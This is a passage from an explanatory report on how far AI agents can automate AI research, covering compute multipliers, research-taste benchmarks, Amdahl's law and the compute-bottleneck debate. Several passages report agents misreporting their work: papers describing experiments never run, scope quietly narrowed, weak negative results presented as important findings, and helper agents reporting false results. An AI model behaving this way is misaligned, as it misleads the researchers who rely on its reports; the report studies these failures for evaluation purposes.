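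They also think a compute multiplier is the wrong way to value much of the work on recipes. As models grow, training can become unstable, memory can run out, and moving data between chips can take too long. They believe the main achievement of model research was overcoming such problems so that developers could use far more computation. Gundlach and colleagues likewise note that several of the changes they tested saved little computation but made training more reliable.

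A study of algorithmic efficiency will credit computation, not the engineers, for the progress made when the engineers in Byrnes's example got their chips back up to 60%, or when the SmolLM3 team fixed the random seeds that were holding their model back. Low multipliers for small changes therefore don't show that frontier models would be nearly as good without incremental work.

### Where large ideas come from

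Gundlach and colleagues describe progress as long periods of refinement interrupted by rare changes of architecture. They suggest that future progress may depend on finding fundamentally new architectures. A common reply is that large ideas needed years of incremental work before they produced results, so it is hard to separate the ideas from the small gains.

Muon, the optimizer that came out of the speedrun, is a well-documented example. Jordan traces a central part of its mathematics to a paper by Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse, and says a draft from Bernstein prompted his group to experiment with it. The group worked out several details by trial and error in a separate contest to train image classifiers quickly. They needed a fast approximation for one step because the exact calculation would have made the optimizer too slow to be useful.

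Adding Muon to the speedrun made training 1.26 times as fast. A round of improvements a week later multiplied the speed by another 1.12, and spreading Muon's extra calculations across the chips multiplied it by 1.16, which brought the total to 1.63. On a logarithmic scale, slightly more than half of Muon's benefit came from the follow-up work. AI agents might have been able to do some of that work. In spring 2026, Prime Intellect found them very good at searching through optimizer settings and combining methods, but poor at coming up with new ideas.

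Mixture-of-experts also became more valuable as people developed it. Gundlach and colleagues give it a multiplier of 2 at every scale. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, cites one estimate of 7 at 10^22 operations and another of 20 at 10^20. The estimates differ widely, but the benefit grows with scale in both of those Forethought cites. Amodei credits DeepSeek's engineers with taking the method further than before, and describes their innovations as mostly about engineering efficiency.

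Reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to work through a problem before answering, depended on earlier progress because it rewards successful attempts and so can't start unless the model sometimes succeeds. Ho thinks it would probably have been a waste of time with a model as small as GPT-2. By 2024 pretrained models were good enough, and Amodei reported that raising spending on this stage from $100,000 to $1 million was enough for huge gains. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in pretraining computation, though the models cost more to run. They don't include this gain in their own total.

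Incremental work was clearly necessary in all three cases, but that doesn't mean it was sufficient. Better pretrained models made reasoning training possible, for example, but someone still had to decide to try it.

Forethought argues that large ideas get easier to recognize as computing budgets grow. If the transformer were invented today, even a badly built one would look far better than an LSTM at current scale, so researchers would need less taste to see its value. On this view, large ideas depend more on having enough chips to test them at scale than on rare insight.

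Small gains may take a lot of computation to find, though. Henry Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the improvements that help most at scale tend to need the most computation to find and confirm. Chinchilla scaling fits this pattern. The original advice on dividing a computing budget was wrong partly because it came from small models, and Byrnes notes that exposing the mistake took a series of very large training runs. The transformer fits the pattern less well, because Gundlach and colleagues measured a roughly eightfold advantage even in tiny models. In these two cases, the radical new design took little computation to test once someone had thought of it, while the adjustment to an existing recipe took a lot.

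## Choosing problems and experiments

Most of the tests described so far come with a score, so the agent never has to decide what counts as progress. Lab researchers often do, and they make other choices that no program can check.

In the SmolLM3 project, Hugging Face chose a problem when it decided to build a model small enough for a phone. The team chose an experiment when it trained a small model with and without the code that split the model across chips. It judged that a result wasn't good enough when it restarted the main run even though the loss was falling.

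Research taste covers all of these, but an AI system could be good at one and bad at another. Tests of research taste in 2026 produced seemingly contradictory results. In one, a model chose experiments more efficiently than the best human experts, while in another, experts firmly rejected everything the agents wrote. The results are easier to reconcile if we look at which choices each test left to the AI.

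### Choosing experiments when there is a score

In an ordinary agent test, a model with good ideas can do badly because its code has bugs. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates choosing experiments from coding them by giving each task to a different agent. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. A second agent, the Coder, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 chip and reports the results without interpreting them. The Researcher reads the report and chooses the next experiment. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, so differences in the final score should come from the choice of experiments. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours in total, whichever comes first.

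Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight tasks secret so that solutions don't end up in training data. The tasks include choosing pretraining data, training language models, predicting human preferences and protecting models against hostile prompts. One task they designed but didn't use gives a good idea of the format. The Researcher has about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages and must select 500 million. A fixed script then trains a small model on the selection. The score is the model's average loss across the nine languages, weighted equally, although the pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu. So the Researcher has to work out how strictly to filter each language and how often to repeat the scarce ones.

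For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to read about the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. The experts directed the same Coder with the same budget, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

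Jaffe and Sherburn report the results as a compute multiplier, applied here to a researcher instead of an improvement:

compute multiplier = chip time the best expert needed to reach a score ÷ chip time the model needed to reach it

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, at 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, so it may have been only slightly more efficient than the experts. Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 both refused one of the tasks. On the other seven, Fable 5.1 had a multiplier of 1.68 and an interval of 0.76 to 3.81, so it may have been no better than the experts. An average Opus 5.5 run cost $282, including chip time, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

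These multipliers apply to experiments run one after another. When a lab runs many at once, it learns less from each result before starting the next, so a multiplier of 2 does not mean it needs only half as many chips.

### Faster, but not much better

Until December 2025, the compute multiplier of the best models doubled about every 14 months. Since then it has doubled every 3.0 months (interval 1.7 to 5.0). Final performance, however, doubled every 14.6 months from 2023 to 2026, with no significant break in the trend. Jaffe and Sherburn measured it on a scale like RE-Bench's, where a weak solution scores 0 and the best expert's result scores 1.

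The two trends can differ because progress usually slows down during an attempt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an expert reaches a score of 0.95 after 20 hours and 1.00 after 40. A model whose score is always about 5% higher will reach 1.00 after 20 hours. This makes it twice as efficient as the expert, though its final score is only about 5% higher. The faster trend therefore matters most to a lab that wants known kinds of result with less chip time, while the slower trend is a better guide for a lab that wants results people haven't been able to get.

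Jaffe and Sherburn found that the strongest experts began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. Agents did better in Prime Intellect's speedrun experiment, where they measured the variation themselves in most runs, but that experiment required repeated runs for a record to count.

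A researcher who can predict an experiment's result doesn't have to use chip time to get it. When Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from four of the tasks, the best models closed about half the gap between a crude guess that the score would be the same as last time and the limit set by random variation. At the current rate, models would close 90% of the gap by October 2030. This progress is much slower than the recent trend in efficiency, so better prediction probably explains only part of the models' gains.

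### The objection that this is still optimization

TasteVal removes the coding from a starter-code optimization task such as METR's budget speedrun, but keeps the fixed problem and the score. An agent can still make progress by hill-climbing, which means trying changes and keeping the ones that raise the score. Two months before TasteVal came out, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) objected to tests of this kind in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They wrote that agents "can't hill-climb their way into choosing a set of candidate hypotheses", or into deciding what evidence would settle a question or recognizing that an approach has failed and they should start again.

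Jaffe and Sherburn accept much of this. They claim to measure only the experimental part of research taste, and say TasteVal leaves out other significant parts, such as picking problems worth solving. They deliberately chose tasks that are easy to check, and scoring usually takes less than ten minutes. They also think progress on TasteVal has come mainly from "shallow and moderate optimization", and may slow if further gains require new ideas.

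Fable 5 sorted 540 of the models' final submissions by novelty. None contained a component new to the research literature, and a search through about 1,600 experiments from the most successful runs found none either. The human experts didn't invent anything on these tasks either. Of their submissions, 20% followed an existing recipe, 72% combined published components and 8% modified a published component. Forty hours on one chip may leave anyone little room for invention, so these results are weak evidence that models can't invent.

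Jaffe and Sherburn also tested how much the models depended on the score by hiding the scoring rule and the data used to check progress for four of the tasks. They told the models only that a hidden score would decide the result. The multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Claude Opus 5, and from 0.14 to 0.057 for Opus 4.5. With so few tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The comparison also favored the experts, who had been able to see their scores.

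In almost every run, both models responded by building their own test. Opus 5 often looked for public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly tested on a set-aside part of its training data, and those results often predicted the real score poorly. Building a substitute measure is a normal part of lab research, and Opus 5 was better at it. But both models still had a narrow goal, and knew that somebody had a correct way to measure success.

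Agents can do very well in such conditions even when they have to come up with the hypotheses. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule. The result also didn't carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

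### The next step in real research sessions

Anthropic has also tested how well Claude chooses experiments in the company's own work, which came without a score. Its researchers often use Claude Code for open-ended investigations, such as finding out why a training run keeps crashing. From sessions between January and March 2026, Anthropic selected 129 moments when the researcher took a wrong turn before recovering. It showed various Claude models the work up to each moment and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better.

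Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. Anthropic warns that this is not a like-for-like comparison, because it chose only moments where it knew the human choice could be improved on. A model that won half the time had therefore only matched researchers' weaker choices. The judge might also have favoured suggestions from models similar to itself.

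The test is still useful for comparing models, and the improvement over five months fits the trend in TasteVal. The test also covers messier work than TasteVal does. But each model made only one suggestion, and nobody carried it out, so the test can't show whether a model would have noticed later that its choice wasn't working.

### Two research questions without a score

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents much more freedom. In what they call a shadow evaluation, an agent gets the main research question from a good paper that is not yet public and tries to answer it. The paper's authors then grade the agent's work. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

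In summer 2026 they did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The Personas paper was about the characters a language model can adopt and how to control them. The TabPFN paper was about models that make predictions from tables of data. The agent working on the TabPFN question had to find a way to detect when new data differs too much from the data the model was built for.

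The agents ran on Opus 4.8, and each had $3,000 of model credits, a separate allowance for chips and full internet access. Kirgis and colleagues gave them five days, then extended the deadline to six after the agents submitted drafts that the agents themselves considered too weak for the conference. People also patched a bug in the agents' software and asked for a clearer rewrite, but gave no research advice. One author from each original paper graded the result as a conference reviewer would.

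| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 | 1 |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

An overall score of 2 means "reject" and 1 means "strong reject". The agents had nevertheless done all the engineering the research required. They reviewed the literature, fixed faults in rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Of the 11 project collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand, 9 had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The reviewers also thought the agents' initial hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own.

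The agents failed mostly at judging results. Kirgis and colleagues identified five recurring failures, the first of which was poor judgement about what publishable research requires. The agents dropped promising hypotheses after weak tests on small datasets that they had made up or picked by hand, then presented the negative results as important findings. The TabPFN agent tried a few signals that didn't work and argued that no working signal existed, which the reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap".

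The agents also responded to problems without much creativity. AI reviewers checked their drafts and found many of the faults that the human reviewers later raised. But the agents answered serious criticisms much as they answered minor ones, by adding caveats or narrowing their claims. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended accepting either paper. It may still have been a poor judge, since both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

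A third failure was that the agents didn't go back and start again. The TabPFN agent discarded six approaches within 14 hours, then spent the rest of the project on its negative result. The Personas agent planned to explore three methods for about 42 hours, but settled on one after five hours, when an early test looked good.

The agents also managed their resources badly and left more than half of their model credits unspent. They lost track of their instructions as the work went on. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, which alone would have disqualified them from the conference.

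Kirgis and colleagues then repeated the TabPFN experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex, OpenAI's own agent software, in case their setup had limited Opus 4.8's performance. GPT-5.6 Sol found a real dataset to work with, whereas Opus 4.8 had relied almost entirely on artificial changes to data. It otherwise failed in much the same ways, but it spent its budget too quickly rather than too slowly. It used up the $3,000 in just over two days, spending most of it on trying out ideas and leaving only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper.

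### How much the rejections show

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers had also already answered the same question themselves and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the study's leaders are known for arguing that runaway self-improvement is unlikely to happen soon, which they disclose as a possible bias. They have released the reviews and much of the other material so that others can check their conclusions. Bias alone is unlikely to explain such low scores and specific complaints, but a fairer reviewer might have judged the papers more favorably.

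The agents also worked under different conditions from the human authors, who spent far longer on their papers and used much more chip time. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, since the agents didn't use all they had and the reviewers objected more to the choice of experiments than to the number. However, the agents had to submit a paper and couldn't report failure instead, which may be why the TabPFN agent turned its failed attempts into a general claim.

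These also weren't the strongest models available at the time. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited what the model could do in frontier AI research.

A later benchmark, *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), covers some newer models, though mostly outside AI research. It collected 15 unpublished research directions in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics from scientists, most of whom had worked at US national laboratories. Nine agents each wrote a follow-up paper on every direction. None of the 135 papers met all of the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, often because they described work the agent had never done. Opus 5.5 passed the integrity check on 4 of its 15 papers and GPT-6 Astra on 11. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so its lead may partly come from grading its own papers. The grading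 was also strict, since failing one item meant failing the whole check.

The agents in this test had the conditions in writing, so they can't have failed simply because they didn't know what the scientists wanted. Lee and colleagues found that agents checked their own work too leniently, seldom abandoned a failing approach and reduced the scope of the task without saying so. The first two problems are close to what Kirgis and colleagues saw with older models. The studies differ on honesty. In the shadow evaluations, the main agents caught false results that their helpers had reported, and gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them.

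### Choosing what to work on

In all of these tests, people had already picked the problem or the research direction. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on an earlier choice by asking them which of two AI safety research proposals was better. A lab that picks a poor proposal can waste months on it, even if its agents run the experiments well.

Nobody has carried out the proposals to see which would work, so Baig and colleagues used the opinions of experienced safety researchers as the standard. Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. The researchers scored them on a five-point scale, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Agreement between researchers was only 53% before the discussions. Afterwards it was 68%, counting only judgements in which researchers said they were strongly confident. The final benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed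 by at least two points, and Baig and colleagues estimate human agreement on these pairs at 77%.

Fable 5 agreed with the researchers' choices 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as guessing. The margin of error is about ±10 percentage points, so Fable 5's result is barely distinguishable from chance. Its agreement was higher, at 69%, on 74 pairs where the two proposals addressed different questions. When both addressed the same question, models may have given too much weight to how directly each proposal answered it.

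The gap between 60% and 77% suggests that models are worse than people at predicting what experienced researchers will prefer. They may be no worse at picking research that succeeds, since researchers can share a mistaken preference. The low initial agreement shows that people find this choice hard, so a lab that used models for it would be replacing a human judgement that is quite unreliable.

METR's November 2026 tests include two more tasks that need judgement. In one, models rated philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's summary of a report by MIT Technology Review. In the other, models designed evaluations. METR found none of the designs useful but does see improvement. It rates Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier models were "clearly below the bar". Presumably a design can meet that bar without being one that METR's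 staff would want to use.

In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) directly compared AI's ability to choose questions with its ability to design studies in political science. They found that the newest models could design better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. Political science is very different from training language models, but the pattern matches the other results. Hall and Myers overstate what TasteVal measures when they describe the recent trend in experimental taste as growth in AI's ability to direct its own research, because Jaffe and Sherburn gave the models their research direction.

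### Which choices each test left to the AI

| Test | Choosing a problem | Choosing experiments | Judging the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TasteVal | People chose it | Tested | Mostly settled by the score |
| Anthropic's next-step test | People chose it | Tested, one step at a time | Not tested |
| Shadow evaluations | People chose the question, agents the angle | Tested | Tested |
| TASTE | Tested, with written proposals | Tested in part, as proposals include an approach | Not tested |
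| METR's judgement tasks | Tested in part, by designing evaluations | Not tested | Tested in part, by rating arguments |

Opus 4.8 took part in both TasteVal and the shadow evaluations, but the results of the two look very different. In TasteVal it was roughly level with the best experts, at 0.84 times their efficiency (interval 0.45 to 1.78). In the shadow evaluations it wrote both of the rejected papers. Since both tests used the same model, the difference must come from the tasks and the way people graded them.

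The most likely explanation is that agents are much better at choosing experiments than at judging results. In TasteVal, an agent that gives up on a good idea too early sees its score stop rising and has a reason to try something else. In the shadow evaluations, nothing forced the agent to notice its mistake. Both models also did much worse in the experiment with hidden scores, where they had to measure their own progress. This supports the explanation, but four tasks are weak evidence. Length may also have contributed, because an agent that loses track of its instructions over several days can fail even if its judgement is good.

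In June, Anthropic likewise said that people were still better at judging which results to trust and when an approach has reached a dead end, and at choosing goals. In a starter-code optimization task, a score replaces most of that judgment.

How much this holds back a lab depends on how much of its progress needs open-ended research, and Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much does. Outsiders have little evidence to judge this by, because Anthropic's redactions to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

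It also depends on how often people have to step in. Choosing a problem may take them little time, as it did in Greenblatt's software projects. Judging results is harder to do in occasional meetings. The Personas agent dropped two of its three methods after five hours, so a supervisor who checked on it once a day would have found out too late to save most of a day's work. One person could set problems for dozens of agents, but would struggle to check all their conclusions every few hours.

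## How automating part of the work changes the speed of research

If agents take over part of a lab's work, its research still has to wait for the people who do the rest. Computer scientists use Amdahl's law to work out how much a program gains when one part of it gets faster, and the same formula works for a research project:

S = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the work that is now automated, s is how many times faster that work becomes, and S is how many times faster the whole project becomes. One of Owen's interviewees expected an agent to automate 60% of their time. Suppose agents do that 60% five times as fast. A ten-week project then takes 5.2 weeks, with four for the remaining work and 1.2 for the automated part, so it goes 1.9 times as fast. Even if the agents took no time at all, the remaining work would still take four weeks, so the project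 can't go more than 2.5 times as fast.

Once agents are fast, widening the range of work they can do helps more than making them faster. In this example, doubling s from 5 to 10 raises the overall speedup from 1.9 to 2.2, while extending automation from 60% of the work to 80% raises it to 2.8. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds this difference into an economic model, in which more efficient AI provides more research labour from the same chips and more capable AI shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. A higher score on a familiar optimization task is mostly evidence that s has risen, because p depends on how many other kinds of work agents can do.

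### What a faster kernel did for Gemini

AlphaEvolve sped up a Gemini kernel by 23% by finding a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication. This cut Gemini's training time by 1%, according to Google DeepMind's announcement of the system, *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast saves about 19% of its own running time. If that saving was 1% of the total training time, the kernel must originally have taken about 5% of the total (0.01 ÷ 0.19). Even a kernel that took no time at all would have cut training time by only about 5%.

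Progress on one component can therefore be fast for a while and then stall. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls this a growth spurt. Some components also have little room for improvement. A kernel that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed, whereas other kinds of algorithm have improved by factors of hundreds or more.

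Even a 1% saving is worthwhile on a training run as large as Gemini's. Google DeepMind also reports that optimizing a kernel now takes days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert effort. This speedup is much larger than 23%, but it applies to engineers' time, so its effect on the lab depends on how much of that time they spent on kernels. Reports like this from production use are still uncommon. *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026), a November survey, compares AlphaEvolve's scheduling work with several similar systems and finds that only AlphaEvolve has reported use in production.

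### When the mix of work changes

Amdahl's law applies to a fixed mix of work, but a lab may change its mix when code becomes quick to write. A team may run ten rough experiments where it used to plan one carefully, and speed up by more than the law predicts. It may also write a lot of code it doesn't need, in which case its research speeds up less than its code output. Staff also move their hours to the remaining work, so someone who measures coding's share of their time afterward might find it small and wrongly conclude that automating coding had little effect.

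METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) tried to allow for these changes in an analysis of Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI had not sped up anything else. His simplest model gives:

researcher uplift = M^β

The uplift is M^β, where M is the factor by which code output increases and β is the share of time that coding used to take. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, the uplift is about 2.8. Under Amdahl's law it could never exceed 2, because half of the work is no faster.

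The two answers differ because Kwa's model lets code partly replace other work. The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. At 0, the two are like left and right shoes, and more of one is useless without more of the other. Above 1, they are fairly good substitutes. Kwa's general formula is:

U = [β g^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ − 1))

U is the uplift and g is the increase in code written per hour of coding. Setting σ to 0 turns this into Amdahl's law. But then researchers would have no use for extra code without extra thinking, so code output could at most double. If the new code is as useful as the old, an eightfold increase is evidence that the mix of work has changed.

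Kwa then worked out what each elasticity would imply, given eight times the code:

| Elasticity between code and other work | Increase in code per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

The uplift barely changes with how well code substitutes for other work. If code is a poor substitute, only an enormous speedup could have led researchers to produce so much of it, and that speedup also frees most of their coding time for other work. If code is a good substitute, a smaller speedup is enough to explain the same output, because researchers choose to spend more time coding. The uplift in the two cases is so similar partly by luck, since the agreement is closest when code output has risen by a factor of about 7.4.

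The weak point is the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In METR's early-2025 experiment, developers seem to have written about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI (margin of error 1.2 to 2.6). Kwa corrects for this, and for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code, and gets an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1. He also gives examples of barely useful code from METR itself, such as a tool that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on each other. Nobody would have written it by hand, so the time AI saved on it greatly overstates its value.

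Kwa's colleague Nate Rush thinks these problems could invalidate the result. He argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5 times than 8. Kwa's simplest formula would then give an uplift of only 1.6. Rush adds that some of the code counted is probably for Anthropic's products, and may help the business without advancing research.

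Kwa's own central estimate is about 2.5. He notes that it could be too low because even a 1.3-fold speedup on work other than coding would raise his simplest estimate from 2.8 to 3.2. Plausible assumptions give estimates from 1.6 to 3.2, so the code count is reasonable evidence that AI helps Anthropic's researchers substantially, but it isn't enough to show whether AI has doubled their output.

### Adding compute

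Researchers also need chips to run experiments, and AI that writes code faster does not by itself provide more of them. Economists often describe production from two inputs with a constant-elasticity formula:

Y = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is research output, K is experiment compute, L is labour, and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity σ now measures how easily labour can replace compute. When σ is 1, the formula becomes Y = K^γ L^(1 − γ).

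Suppose the two inputs have equal weights, each starts at 1, and a lab gets ten times the labour but no more chips. With an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and output rises to 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/10), or about 1.8 times its old level. With an elasticity of 1, output rises to the square root of 10, or about 3.2 times its old level. The table extends the calculation to other elasticities and to 900 times the labour, a figure Forethought asked AI researchers about in interviews.

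| Elasticity between labour and compute | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 900 times the labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 3.0 | 17 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 30 | None |

The elasticity matters far more for forecasts of full automation than for estimates of what agents do today. With ten times the labour, the highest output in the table is less than twice the lowest, but with 900 times the labour it is 15 times the lowest. The equal weights also matter. If labour's weight were 0.3 instead of 0.5, the ceiling on output at an elasticity of 0.5 would fall from 2 to 1.4.

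### Five researchers and 900 times the labour

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine 30 AI copies of each employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Extra chips would run the copies, while compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its usual rate.

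Most of the five interviewees said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run. One said that experiments were already queuing for chips, so more labour would not bring an enormous speedup. Overall they thought AI progress might be 2 to 20 times as fast, but were very uncertain. In the table above, 900 times the labour produces speedups in that range with elasticities from 0.5 to a little over 0.9, so the interviews do little to narrow down the elasticity.

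Their individual answers show where they disagreed:

- One thought three years of progress would take two, and ten years would take four or five.
- Another thought three years would take about four months, but ten years would still take three or four.
- A third thought 60 years of progress would take three.

The first expected the speedup to grow over time, while the second expected it to fade. They also disagreed about how much compute better work could save. Estimates of the gain from never having a bug in an experiment ranged from 5% to a factor of 5, partly because some people counted only coding errors, while others included experiments designed to answer the wrong question.

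Small experiments looked easiest to speed up, since writing the code often takes longer than running them. But some methods work only at large scale. One interviewee gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's preferences and works with GPT-3 but might not have helped GPT-2.

The interviews took place in March 2024, before agents could do much research work. Forethought found the five interviewees through its own contacts and thinks their views best represent researchers who expect fairly fast progress. Even these interviewees mostly expected compute to limit a fully automated lab.

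### The dispute over the compute bottleneck

Epoch AI has argued that a shortage of compute would soon stop AI from accelerating its own progress through better software alone. It pointed to an estimated elasticity of substitution of about 0.7 between labour and capital in US manufacturing. If AI research were similar, no amount of labour could make progress six times as fast with the same chips.

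Tom Davidson, replying in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), doubts that estimates from factories apply to AI research. The estimates usually come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about two, while automation could change it by a factor of thousands or more. They also measure the effect of hiring more workers, not of having smarter or faster ones. Economists tend to find higher elasticities over longer periods, because businesses reorganize to use whichever input has become plentiful. Davidson thinks fast AI workers could reorganize a lab in days or weeks.

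He also argues that researchers need experiments rather than compute as such. If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments at the same level of capability. A sceptic could answer that only experiments close in size to the largest models count, and that each of those needs more and more compute. Davidson responds that algorithmic progress has not slowed over the past ten years, even though the world can now run far fewer of these experiments because the largest training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips. This is a good reply, but Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the measured progress came from methods whose benefit grows with training budgets, so the steady trend may owe more to growing budgets than Davidson allows.

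Davidson's best guess is an elasticity between about 0.83 and 1. In that range, limited compute hardly slows progress until labour has grown by a factor of about 100,000. He chose this range partly because he finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 hard to believe. He bases that judgement on talking to researchers and thinking through what unlimited AI labour could do, not on measurement. He concedes that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

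*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity from the choices labs have made. It uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, a period when compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay. The more a lab increases its compute per employee as compute gets cheaper, the easier it must be to substitute one for the other. The resulting estimate is 2.58, which would mean that compute is hardly a bottleneck.

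They then replaced compute with the number of experiments a lab could run at close to the size of its largest models. Each of these experiments had become more expensive, and the estimate dropped to −0.10. An elasticity can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. An elasticity of 0 would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without more large experiments.

The data are too weak to decide between the two results. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute. An error in that ratio would matter little if the true ratio was constant, but if it changed over time, both estimates could be unreliable. The second estimate is especially vulnerable because a fixed ratio implies that the number of large experiments never changed. In a later Epoch AI study by Wu and Denain, final training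 runs took less than 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, so the one-third figure itself now looks far too low.

The question was still open in September 2026. Cunningham, Whitfill, Wu and colleagues call these estimates inconclusive. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter, Davidson, Clark and colleagues (2026) call the evidence on compute mixed. They explain that the answer depends on whether experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs. Researchers can already make some predictions from very small experiments, and more research might improve these predictions.

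The work on optimizers by Qiu and colleagues is a small example of how labour could replace compute. They thought carefully about how settings should change with model size, which made their small experiments more informative.

### Work that frees compute

Speeding up kernels and training code is one of the kinds of lab work that starter-code optimization tasks represent best, and it also lets a lab do more with its chips. This matters most if compute is the bottleneck. For the lab with ten times the labour and an elasticity of 0.5, doubling what its chips can do would raise output from 1.8 to 3.3 times the original level. With an elasticity of 1, it would raise output from 3.2 to 4.5 times the original level, a smaller proportional gain.

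But these savings are limited. Olmo 3's pretraining run used about 41% of its chips' theoretical capacity, so perfect code could have made it at most 2.4 times as fast. A commercial lab that already uses more of its chips' capacity has less to gain. Better algorithms have no such obvious limit, and a lab can also save compute by choosing experiments well, as the best models did in TasteVal.

Whether the saving eases the bottleneck again depends on the size of the experiments. Whitfill and Wu point out that a more efficient algorithm benefits research runs and frontier training runs equally. If a lab uses the gain to train a larger model, and its experiments must grow to match, it can't run any more experiments than before.

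Agents use compute that could otherwise run the experiments they propose. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. The formula assumes that labour can grow while experiment compute stays fixed, which is true only if the lab buys more chips or the agents use little compute.

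### Labour uplift and acceleration of progress

Labour uplift is the factor by which AI raises the output of research staff, with compute held fixed. Acceleration of progress is how many times faster models improve than they did before. Labour uplift can be much larger than the acceleration, because progress also depends on compute.

Even labour uplift can mean several things. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests that a fourfold uplift could mean AI is as useful to a company as having all its technical staff work four hours for every hour they work now. Kwa calls this serial uplift, and distinguishes it from parallel uplift, where AI is as useful as having more researchers. Having four times as many people usually achieves less than having the same people work four times as fast, because a larger staff may duplicate each other's work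 or have to wait for each other's results. A commenter on the Redwood Research blog adds that neither comparison is exact, because very fast people writing code by hand would still write less of it than ordinary people with AI, and would do more of other kinds of work instead.

To get from uplift to the speed of research, Kwa uses a rough formula from Greenblatt:

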